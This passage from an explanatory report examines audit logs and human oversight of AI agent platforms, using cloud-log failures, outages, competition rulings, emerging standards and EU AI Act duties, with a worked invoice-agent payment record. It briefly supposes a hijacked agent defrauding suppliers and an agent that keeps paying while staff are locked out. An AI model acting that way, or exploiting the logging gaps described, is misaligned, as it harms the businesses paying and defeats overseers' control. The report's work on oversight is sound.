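Microsoft turned the log on for the victims it identified, but could not recover earlier events. It first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed the date was 6 June. Microsoft had taken some of its information from internal logs and gave Commerce only part of the data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity, because the British victims didn't have the premium log either.

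Microsoft also got its public explanation wrong. In September 2023, it wrote in a blog post that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. By November, it had told the board it had no evidence of this, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

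The board recommended that cloud providers include basic audit logs at no extra charge. Microsoft had already begun to do this. In July 2023, it announced that its standard plan would include detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other kinds of log data, and that it would keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. In February 2024, it extended the change to all US federal agencies.

Free logs alone would probably not have been enough. State's staff had spent three years learning what normal mailbox access looked like. The board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. A small customer also needs alerts that work without much setup, or an outside firm to watch the log.

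Agent platforms still have versions of the same problem. A manufacturer that turned on Anthropic's Compliance API only after a suspicious payment would, like Commerce, have good records of later activity but none of the incident itself.

### The logs that Microsoft lost

Paying for logs doesn't help if the provider loses them. On 2 September 2024, the programs that collect logs from many Microsoft services began to fail. According to SC Media, Microsoft caused the fault while fixing a limit in its logging service.

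The fault caused a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other and none can continue. CISO2CISO explains that the programs kept saving records on the local machine but stopped uploading them. If the local storage filled up before someone restarted the system, new records overwrote old ones. For example, if a machine had room for five days of records and its program was stuck for twelve, the records from the first seven days were permanently lost.

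Microsoft started investigating on 6 September and fixed the problem on 30 September, according to Techzine. Its notice to customers, which Business Insider saw, gave the affected period as 2 to 19 September, but SC Media reports gaps into early October. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had informed all affected customers, but SC Media mentions a report of at least two that it had not informed.

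The affected products included Entra, which records who signs in, and Sentinel, which customers use to look for suspicious activity. One fault left gaps in both, though a company might have thought of them as two separate safeguards. The same could happen on an agent platform where the audit log, the usage meter and the alerts all depend on one program to report events.

A tamper-evident log would have had the same gaps, and so would an export taken after the faulty program. The €1 test payment suggested earlier would work better, but the manufacturer should schedule it daily rather than only after platform updates, because it won't know when the provider changes its internal software.

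### When sign-in fails along with the service

A fault in one AWS region, in northern Virginia, disrupted services for about fourteen and a half hours, starting on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the automatic system that manages the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.

Several copies of a program update these addresses. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy was deleting old lists at that moment, so it deleted the list now in use. This left DynamoDB without any addresses, and the system couldn't repair itself, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

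| Service | What happened | When (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in to AWS's console | Many logins failed, including some outside the region | 11:51 pm to 1:25 am |
| Temporary credentials for software | Errors and delays | 11:51 pm to 1:19 am, then 8:31 to 9:59 am |
| Support cases | Customers could not open, view or update them | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am |
| New servers | Many would not start or could not connect | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm |
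| Servers already running | Stayed healthy | Throughout |

Identity services failed along with the services they protect, but recovered hours before most of them. Converge Digest's *DNS Failure Triggers Multi-Service AWS Disruption in US-EAST-1* (2025) also lists AWS's monitoring service, CloudWatch, among those disrupted, and another Converge Digest report adds AWS's audit log, CloudTrail. These lists don't show whether AWS lost any records or only delivered them late.

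If the invoice agent had already been running on one of the healthy servers, didn't need DynamoDB, and had a bank login that was valid for another hour, it could have kept scheduling payments while the finance manager was locked out of the console. A payment limit at the bank or a phone call to the bank could still have limited or stopped the payments. This is a good practical argument for out-of-band oversight, and the manufacturer could test its setup by trying to stop the agent without using the provider's login.

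The AWS outage also affected people who had never been AWS customers. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports that people lost access to ChatGPT and Perplexity. A company that keeps a second model in reserve should therefore check that the two don't depend on the same cloud region.

Microsoft had a similar failure on 12 November 2026. In its incident report, Microsoft (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden Windows defect that made its email servers unresponsive under heavy load. Customers had trouble with email and Copilot, and also with Defender (which detects threats), Intune (which manages devices) and Purview (which holds the audit logs). More than 30 hours after it began investigating, Microsoft still had no estimate of when it would fully resolve the outage, according to *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026).

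### Why so few customers switch

Fifty cloud providers of equal size could each have charged extra for logs or lost them. When only a few providers dominate, customers also have fewer places to go. In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded after a long investigation that competition in cloud services was not working well. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) estimated these shares of sales in the UK and the European Economic Area for 2024:

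| Type of service | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as processing and storage | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| Platforms for building and running applications | 20–30% | 10–20% | 5–10% |

Less than 1% of customers changed provider each year. Satisfied customers also stay, so this figure alone doesn't prove lock-in. But the CMA found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, and that switching providers was difficult. As an illustration, it calculated that prices 5% too high would cost UK customers about £500 million a year. IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’* reported that both companies rejected the findings.

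One obstacle was egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. These fees most affect small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Another was that each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so software and staff skills don't transfer easily. Discounts for committing to a level of spending also tie customers to a provider, but the CMA found that they did not harm competition, because rivals could profitably match them.

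Egress fees are probably a minor issue for agent records. If the manufacturer kept up to 1 MiB of every tool result, its logs would grow by about 2,300 gigabytes a year. At a typical list price of 9 cents per gigabyte, moving a year of logs would cost about $200, far less than the cost of the staff time needed to export and check them. A common format would save more than free transfers.

The CMA's findings on software licensing may be more relevant. Many companies can't easily do without Microsoft products such as Windows Server. AWS and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for this software than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers, which made their clouds more expensive. A model provider could similarly charge more when customers use its model through an independent oversight platform. When Anthropic stopped covering outside agent software under its flat-rate subscriptions, the effect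 was similar, whatever the reason.

### What regulators have done since

The 2025 investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA impose specific rules on them. The CMA announced in *Actions on cloud and business software* (March 2026) that it would rely on voluntary changes for now. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* says the companies offered these changes in return.

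Both companies agreed to let UK customers move their data out free of charge for at least 180 days when they switch, even if they are moving only one service. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds in regular use, as the Data Act already required in the EU. They are building direct connections between their data centres. The CMA said it was not yet clear how much this would help and planned to review progress after six months.

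The CMA found no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so it opened a separate investigation into the company's business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and a final decision is due by 13 February 2027. According to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), the CMA may then look at AI features and security software as well as licensing. That work could cover some of Microsoft's oversight tools.

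The European Union has gone further with its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. To qualify, a company normally needs 45 million monthly users in the EU, among other criteria. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that cloud providers had escaped this test because they mostly sell to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, that did not depend on the number of users.

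On 8 December 2026, the European Commission named Amazon and Microsoft as the first gatekeepers for cloud services. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their size, their lasting lead and the proprietary features that make it hard for customers to leave. The companies have six months to comply with duties that include continuous data portability. Fines can reach 10% of global turnover. Amazon plans to appeal, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026).

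Kirkwood notes that lawmakers wrote few of the DMA's duties with cloud services in mind. A third investigation, into whether the law is suitable for the cloud, is still open. Even if it is suitable, the duties will apply to AWS and Azure nearly twenty years after they took the lead. Agent platforms are months old, so a requirement to make records portable would be much easier to add now, before customers have years of approvals stored in incompatible formats.

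### What customers gained

Large cloud providers can also protect many customers at once. When Microsoft revoked Storm-0558's key, the hackers lost their access everywhere. No legitimate system was using that key any more, so any further use had to be an attack, which helped Microsoft identify the victims. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, only Microsoft could have identified most of them. However, the key was so dangerous because one company ran so many mailboxes.

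The same reach makes good default settings valuable. In 2022, Microsoft reported that organisations using its security defaults, which require a second login step, had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers overall. Those organisations may differ in other ways, but the defaults took little effort to adopt. When Microsoft added better logs to its standard plan, even customers who had never heard of MailItemsAccessed benefited.

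Large providers can also fix a fault for everyone. After the outage, AWS switched off its faulty address system worldwide without waiting for customers to install anything. Public criticism also seems to have prompted some improvement at Microsoft. Robert Joyce, a member of the board that criticised the company, wrote of "significant effort by Microsoft" to replace outdated technology and strengthen its security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). Customers told the CMA that cloud services gave them better quality, more innovation and advantages over running their own systems.

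### How far does the comparison hold?

A cloud customer usually writes its own application. If the manufacturer wrote ordinary software to match invoices with orders and ran it on AWS, AWS could delay the software or lose its logs, but the manufacturer's code would decide which invoices to pay. If the software approved a fake invoice, the manufacturer could read the code to find out why, and AWS would have no reason to hide the mistake.

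A model provider supplies the agent's judgement as well as the platform. If Claude approves a fake invoice on Anthropic's platform, Anthropic holds the record of its own model's mistake, and no one can find the cause by reading a few lines of code. The conflict of interest is therefore probably greater than it was in cloud computing. The closest parallel is the Storm-0558 intrusion, where Microsoft was explaining its own failure from evidence that its customers mostly couldn't see.

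In other ways, customers of model providers are better off than cloud customers. Microsoft and AWS have led the cloud market for nearly twenty years, while AI models overtake one another every few months. Changing models can also be easier than changing clouds, because the rest of the system can stay the same. Most companies in the a16z survey used several model families, whereas the CMA found that small and medium-sized companies rarely used more than one cloud. These groups aren't directly comparable, but using several models seems much more common than using several clouds.

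Oversight resembles cloud computing more closely than models do. Changing the model accounted for only about a quarter of the estimated cost of moving the invoice agent. Most of the rest was for identities, policies and records, which differ between platforms much as cloud services do. Model providers could therefore compete fiercely even if customers hardly ever leave their oversight platforms.

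AI may make it easier to move between platforms. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching clouds "at least to a degree". AWS and Microsoft have also adopted shared standards for connecting agents to their services. An agent could quickly translate the manufacturer's payment rules for a new platform, though people would still have to approve the translated rules.

AI could also strengthen the cloud providers' position. In 2025, the CMA found that AI capabilities played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, but expected this role to grow. By December 2026, the European Commission thought that heavy investment in AI was reinforcing dependence on AWS and Azure. If companies start buying agents from the cloud provider that already holds their data, they could end up switching models almost as rarely as they switch clouds.

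## What would a portable audit standard contain?

The EU's new duties for AWS and Microsoft should make it easier to take data out of their clouds, but the data can still be of little use on another platform. If the manufacturer exports a year of agent logs and its new platform can't identify which payments a person approved, someone has to work that out by hand. A portable audit standard would define a set of fields and their meanings, so that any platform could write records that any auditor could read. No finished standard does all of this for agents, though several cover parts of it.

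### A record of the steel payment

A useful record needs at least eight fields. This example covers the €48,000 steel payment. The names, numbers and versions are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent, and the party it acts for | Invoice agent, run 0931; acts for the manufacturer's finance department |
| Model and configuration | Claude Sonnet 5.5 for all 12 calls; harness version 14; instructions version 22; payment and bank-detail guardrails both loaded |
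| Policy in force | Version 6: "A person must approve any payment above €10,000 or to a bank account not on file" |
| Action and result | Schedule €48,000 to supplier 118 for order 7802; held on 24 November 2026 at 02:15 (UTC+1); sent at 08:41; bank reference 55-2071 |
| Approval | User 2093, finance manager, approved this amount and account at 08:40; the screen showed the invoice and the order |
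| Consumption | 16,400 tokens of new input, 58,000 reread from the cache and 3,000 of output; $0.077 |
| Coverage | Run finished; includes all 12 model calls and 11 tool calls; leaves out the scanned invoice, which the manufacturer stores |
| Proof of integrity | Added at 09:00: an inclusion proof and a root signed by an outside witness |

The software can complete this record only after the payment has gone out. It should also write a shorter one at 02:15, in case something fails overnight. Adding the approval to that earlier record would break its proof of integrity, so the later record has to refer back to it instead. (The cost is a little above the usual six cents because the cache expired while the payment waited.)

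The configuration field should list what was actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a software package can silently load a reduced set of rules while keeping its usual name and version. Recording which model handled each call would also reveal a fallback to another model during the job.

The policy field needs the wording of the rule, because an entry such as "policy check passed" would be true even if someone had raised the limit to €50,000 the previous afternoon and lowered it again in the morning.

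### The same record on another platform

If the manufacturer moves to another provider and loads the record there, the action and result keep their meaning best. An amount, a currency and a time with its time zone mean the same everywhere, and anyone with access to the bank's records can look up the reference. The cost in dollars also keeps its meaning, but the token counts are hard to compare because each provider's tokenizer divides text differently.

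The new platform can display the policy but can't enforce it, because it is written as a sentence. The platform could check the old payment against the €10,000 limit, but to check whether the bank account was "on file", it would need the manufacturer's supplier list as it stood that night.

Internal numbers lose their meaning when records move to a new platform. "User 2093" identifies nobody without the old staff directory, so the record should also give the person's role. "Instructions version 22" is useless unless the manufacturer kept the text. The new platform can read that run 0931 acted for the finance department, but to confirm this it needs a signed credential from the old provider, the key to verify it, and a reason to trust that provider.

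The coverage field still helps, since the new platform can count the tool calls it received and detect if there are only nine. The proof of integrity works on any platform that has the hash function and the witness's key, but it covers the exact characters of the original record. If the new platform stores "€48,000" as "48000.00 EUR", the hash no longer matches, so the manufacturer must keep the original record alongside the converted one.

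### Forrester's three gaps

In spring 2026, Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* described three gaps that prevent companies from overseeing agents the same way on every platform.

The main standard for what software records about an agent is OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions, a set of shared names for things like model calls, tool calls and token counts. Forrester found that the conventions could describe what happened during a run but not which business policy applied or who the agent was "in governance terms".

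The gap in identity and policy propagation concerns the description that should travel with an agent. The invoice agent's description should list the model, tools, permissions and spending limit its developer gave it, and should stay with the agent from testing into daily use, including on another company's platform. Forrester thinks this gap matters most because the others depend on it.

The remaining gap is the lack of a common format for exchanging information between systems. Suppose the manufacturer lowers its payment limit to €5,000 in a control plane that oversees agents on three platforms. Without a common format, the manufacturer needs a separate connection to each platform to send that change. The same problem arises when a platform needs to send the control plane a warning that an agent is behaving oddly.

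Forrester had also polled 47 technology vendors in late February. Of those that took part, 79% saw control planes as a distinct kind of product, 92% had assigned a manager or team to one, and 40% reported that customers were formally asking for one. The last figure is probably the most informative, because vendors have a reason to say their product category is real. But that figure also comes from the vendors. None of these results shows whether the vendors' products could exchange records.

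### What exists in late 2026

Parts of the sample record could already use existing formats. The entries for FOCUS, MCP and A2A follow Forrester's assessment from the spring.

| Existing work | Fields it could help with | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions | Model, actions, token counts | In development |
| Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open format for security events | Accounts, actions and results | Version 1.0 came out in 2023; covers security events in general |
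| FOCUS, the FinOps Foundation's billing format | Consumption | In use for cloud, software and AI bills |
| MCP, which connects agents to tools | Actions and results | In very wide use, but as a connection and not an audit format |
| A2A, Google's protocol for agents that work together | Identity, through "agent cards" | Available; the cards describe what an agent can do, not what it did |
| W3C decentralised identifiers, which a holder proves with a cryptographic key | Identity | A web standard since 2022; early adoption for agents, mostly between organisations |
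| ISO/IEC 24970, on AI logging | Time, source, event and content | Final draft in June 2026 |
| IETF drafts on auditing and delegation | Identity, authority and integrity | Early proposals |

Demand for the billing format should grow. Forrester cites a survey in which 98% of teams that manage technology spending now manage AI spending, up from 63% in 2025.

The instrumentation gap has narrowed. Successive versions of OpenTelemetry's conventions added MCP calls, cached tokens and reasoning tokens (Greptime, 2026). The project moved the conventions into their own repository in June, but they were still in development and had no official release there by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

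OpenTelemetry's conventions are unfinished, and version 1.37 renamed the field for the company that supplies the model. Under *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, existing software should keep using the older conventions unless someone switches on the new ones. Two platforms could both follow OpenTelemetry and still put the provider's name in different fields, so an auditor who searched only one field would miss the other platform's records.

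ISO/IEC 24970 is closer to completion but specifies less. The draft that national standards bodies voted on, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists possible parts of a log entry, including a timestamp, a source, an event type and the content. It also requires developers to document how a system handles failures such as full log memory, which caused Microsoft's programs to overwrite records in 2024. But its detailed data model is only an example in an annex, so two platforms could follow the standard and still be unable to read each other's logs without converting them.

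*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the text had reached its final draft. DIN, the German standards body, already gives it a 2026 date, though its *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows the European version still in final draft. A separate European standard on logging is further behind. Its draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out for comment in May.

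Of the gaps, exchange between systems seems to have changed the least. Forrester wrote that integrating the various standards "is nobody's job yet", and no common format for policy changes appears to have emerged since.

### Progress on identity

Several bodies are working on identity, and they don't yet agree on what to identify. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from May, would let an auditor trace an action from the user's original intent through every transfer of authority to the result. One example use is payments by agents. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless it is renewed.

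Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) asked the IETF for a session on whether to set up a working group. Thomas Fossati objected in the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (IETF, 2026) that the plan overlapped a lot with the work of existing groups. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but the session took place at its November meeting in San Francisco.

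*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a related discussion there about the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Suppose the invoice agent starts a second agent to check a supplier's bank details. The bank may need to know only that the request comes from the manufacturer's approved software, but an investigator would want to know which of the two agents sent it, so one identifier may not suit both.

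Authority also has to pass between companies. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a service that must judge permissions issued by another organisation, usually with no prior agreement between them. In the invoice example, the bank would have to decide whether to accept the manufacturer's word that its agent may pay. The draft also proposes that each transfer of authority should only narrow it, so an agent with a €10,000 limit could give a sub-agent a €2,000 limit but not a €20,000 one. Sudeep Goswami, whose company Traefik Labs sells software in this field, likewise told Nashawaty in *AI governance shifts toward provable control* (2026) "that authority should shrink and not leak out".

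At a meeting of the web standards body W3C in April, the company Vouched demonstrated an extension of MCP that adds identity, delegation and audit trails, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). The minutes also record that the group banned AI agents from its mailing list so that it could attribute every message to a person. *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF, which oversees identification codes for companies, and FIDO, which sets login standards, are also working on trust and human approval for agents. GLEIF's company codes could fill the "party it acts for" field, and a secure login based on FIDO's standards could support the approval field.

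In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Its aims are to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols, and advance research on agent security and identity. NIST (2026) invited comments on agent security until 9 March and on its identity project until 2 April, and planned sessions from April on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors.

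In their concept paper for the identity project, Booth and colleagues started with basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity needs to include. The project covers logging as well as identification and permissions. Attribit ID's *The NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* criticises the project for leaving out revocation, which ends an agent's access when its work is over. This omission matters to a customer that changes platforms and has to cancel its old agent's bank login.

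Since then, NIST has published a series of posts based partly on the comments. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, covers design principles. The posts are useful groundwork, but they don't yet provide a format that the manufacturer could ask a supplier to use. Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said in August that the government itself had no unified way to identify agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

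The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents, mainly during training and evaluation. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) includes collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. A common record would make this easier.

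### Could a standard come too early?

Standardizing early can lock in a design that people would soon have improved. If everyone had settled on version 1.36 of OpenTelemetry's conventions, the format would have had no agreed way to record MCP calls or reasoning tokens. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is in use.

Agents will change a lot, which is a good reason to keep the required part of the standard small. An auditor will still want to know how much an agent paid, to whom, under which rule and with whose approval. A standard could define those fields now, give every record a version number, and let platforms add optional fields for newer features. Forrester recommends adopting OpenTelemetry's conventions even while they are experimental, because it expects adding instrumentation later to cost far more than keeping up with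 changes.

Every month of waiting for a common format also adds records that someone will have to convert. The manufacturer can reduce this work by keeping its own record of the wording of its policies and the names of its approvers, whatever happens to the standards.

### Who would write it?

Large providers can afford to send engineers to years of standards meetings, but few manufacturers can. Anthropic created MCP and Google created A2A, so companies that sell agents have already shaped how agents connect. A provider might reasonably support common fields for tool calls but argue that the coverage field should be optional, because that field shows what the provider's own log leaves out.

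Excluding providers would be a mistake, since they know best what their software can record. Forrester also thinks the current variety of protocols comes from real differences in purpose rather than rivalry. Testing the standard would be a better safeguard. The IETF requires at least two independent implementations that work together before it gives a specification its highest status. For an audit standard, two competing platforms could exchange the steel payment record, and an auditor could then use each platform to determine who approved the payment, under which rule, and what the log left out. If the answers differed, the standard would need more work.

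### What would the records reveal?

Detailed records can expose the people who use an agent. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline only needs to know which flight to book. If every service recorded the same agent ID in the same format, anyone who obtained several of those logs could link them and learn much more about the person.

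The privacy risk therefore comes partly from portability. A standard could reduce it by giving the agent a different ID for each outside service and letting only the deployer link those IDs. It could also hash each field separately, as a Merkle tree does with records. The manufacturer could then show the bank the amount and the policy while withholding the approver's name, and the bank could still check that the visible fields were unchanged. As Flanagan points out, a service can often confirm that an agent has permission without knowing who gave it.

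These measures slow some investigations. If a hijacked agent defrauded five suppliers under five IDs, the suppliers would need the manufacturer's help to discover that the same agent was responsible. The delay seems acceptable for ordinary business, provided an auditor or a court can obtain the link between the IDs when necessary.

### A portable record can still be wrong

Portability and independence of evidence are separate qualities. A provider's log could contain all the required fields in a perfect format and still be false, while a bank's printed statement may be independent of the model provider but tedious to load into any software.

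If the provider's software wrongly records that the finance manager approved the steel payment, the export will still contain a valid time, user number and policy version, and the new platform will accept them all. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an ordinary provider log stays at grade 1 for evidence no matter how easily it can be moved between platforms.

Software that checks only the form of a record can miss a change in its content. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification firm that found changes in 298 web pages, 294 of which had stayed the same length, so comparing lengths alone would have missed nearly all the changes. Similarly, a test that every field is present would not detect that €48,000 had become €84,000.

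A record can name the wrong model provider even if nobody has falsified it. OpenTelemetry's documentation warns that the recorded provider may differ from the actual one, because the software fills in the field from the information available to it. If a reseller swapped Claude for a cheaper model, the manufacturer's software could keep recording "Anthropic" in the correct field.

With a common format, outside auditors can use their own tools instead of the provider's dashboard, compare several providers in the same way, and start work for a new client more cheaply. The format would also make records from the provider, the manufacturer's gateway and the bank easier to compare.

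The standard could also label each entry with the party that supplied it. The ISO/IEC draft already suggests a source for each log entry. In the steel record, the amount and the hold could come from the manufacturer's payment tool, the approver from its staff directory, and the payment reference from the bank. The model's name, the token counts and the statement that all 12 model calls are present would come from the provider alone. An auditor could then see which entries to check against another source and which ones nobody outside the provider can yet confirm.

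## What does the law already require?

No EU, UK or US law yet sets a common format for records of what an agent did. Several rules require a log, an audit or a way to leave a supplier, but most cover only certain uses or industries, and some have not yet taken effect.

| Law or commitment | Who it mainly binds | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use them | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
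| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that develop them | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Data Act, switching rules | Cloud and similar services | Since 12 September 2025; switching charges end on 12 January 2027 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their technology suppliers | Since 17 January 2025 |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Rules since 1 January 2025 |
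| White House Accord | AI companies that signed it | Voluntary; outside auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

### Is the invoice agent high-risk?

The AI Act's logging and oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products, such as lifts or toys, or if its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes some uses in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply it. A final version was expected by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

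The list is exhaustive, and paying suppliers' invoices isn't on it, so the manufacturer's agent is almost certainly not high-risk, however much money it handles. Requiring the finance manager's approval doesn't change this, because the classification depends on the system's purpose.

A new task could make the agent high-risk. If it also scored the accounts clerks on how well they handled invoices, it would probably fall under the employment heading. If it assessed customers' credit, it would stay off the high-risk list as long as those customers were all companies, but checking a sole trader's personal finances could put it on the list. Dividing the work among several agents wouldn't avoid the rules, because the guidelines treat linked agents with a shared high-risk purpose as one system.

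If a company advertises a general-purpose system for almost any use and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the system as intended for those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. "Legal provider" here means a provider in this sense, as distinct from a model provider. A manufacturer that builds an agent on Claude for its own use could therefore be both the legal provider and the deployer, with Anthropic supplying a component.

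### Logging and human oversight

If the manufacturer does have its agent score the clerks, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 12*. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the people who verified a match. For other systems, the legal provider has to work out which events are relevant.

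Article 14, on human oversight, requires the system's design to let people understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The legal provider either builds in the oversight measures or identifies those the deployer should take.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The manufacturer would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the agent. If it had reason to think the agent posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to suspend use of the agent and tell the legal provider and the authorities. It would also have to tell the clerks about the system before using it.

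It is less clear what would prove that oversight took place. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that deployers should name the reviewer and document the reviewer's powers, the triggers for intervention and what happened, because an organisation chart isn't enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 for high-risk work shared between people and AI. Many failures in such work come from confusion over who was responsible for what. Article 12's wording is general enough to allow this reading but doesn't clearly require it.

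### When is a log "under their control"?

The legal provider and the deployer must each keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and Article 26). The Act does not define control.

On a narrow reading, a company controls the logs on its own systems. On a broader one, it also controls logs that it can retrieve, keep or delete elsewhere. The German technology association VDE leans towards the broader reading, since it paraphrases the deployer's duty as covering logs "subject to user access". The choice matters most when a provider hosts the agent:

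| Record | Who controls it on the narrow reading | Who controls it on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Session history on Anthropic's hosted platform | Anthropic | Anthropic and the manufacturer |
| Session history on a self-hosted platform | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Log of the manufacturer's own payment tool | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Hidden reasoning that Anthropic doesn't export | Anthropic | Anthropic |

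The narrow reading could leave a serious gap, because nobody would have to preserve the hosted session history, which is the main record of what the agent did. If the manufacturer is both legal provider and deployer, the retention duties fall on it alone, but it would not control that history. Anthropic would control it but have no duty under either article to keep it.

The broad reading closes this gap and fits the deployer's duty to monitor the agent. One objection is that a customer can't guarantee that records on someone else's computers will be kept. A sensible compromise would require the manufacturer to export the records it can, without holding it responsible for those it could never obtain. No court has applied these duties to such an agent, because the duties haven't taken effect yet.

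Even a customer that accepts the broad reading could fall slightly short of the six-month minimum. Anthropic's downloadable audit log covers the past 180 days, but six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, so the customer would need to save its own copy before the oldest entries disappear.

The parties can settle much of this by contract. Under Article 25, the legal provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply. The manufacturer could use that agreement to require Anthropic to keep the session history for a year and export it on request.

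### What the 2026 delay changed

The duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

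Systems already on the market by the new dates are also exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a supplier has sold one unit before the date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. The exemption suits a machine that stays the same for ten years better than an agent whose AI model changes every few months. The regulation doesn't settle whether a new AI model counts as a significant design change, so it is unclear how long an agent would stay exempt.

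The same regulation strengthened some duties. It added fines for suppliers that fail to make the written agreement under Article 25. It also requires the original provider of a system to help a customer that turns the system into a high-risk one, for example by sharing documentation and known failure modes. A provider can avoid having to help by clearly specifying that customers must not make that change.

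### The Commission's powers over model providers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, apply however a customer uses the model. Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models and tell companies that build on them about their capabilities and limits. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

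The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and impose fines. According to The Next Web, the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office also supervises AI systems when the same company develops the system and the general-purpose model behind it, with some exceptions. Claude Cowork would qualify, because Anthropic develops both the system and the model. The AI Office has legal power to inspect premises, order a company to preserve data and appoint outside auditors. An auditor appointed by a public authority, with a legal right to see the evidence, could reach the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for principal independence.

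The AI Office can't use these powers to enforce the high-risk duties until those duties apply, and an order to preserve data can't recover a log that was never kept. National authorities would usually supervise a manufacturer that built its own agent on Claude. If that agent caused harm, one authority might have to investigate the agent while another investigated the model.

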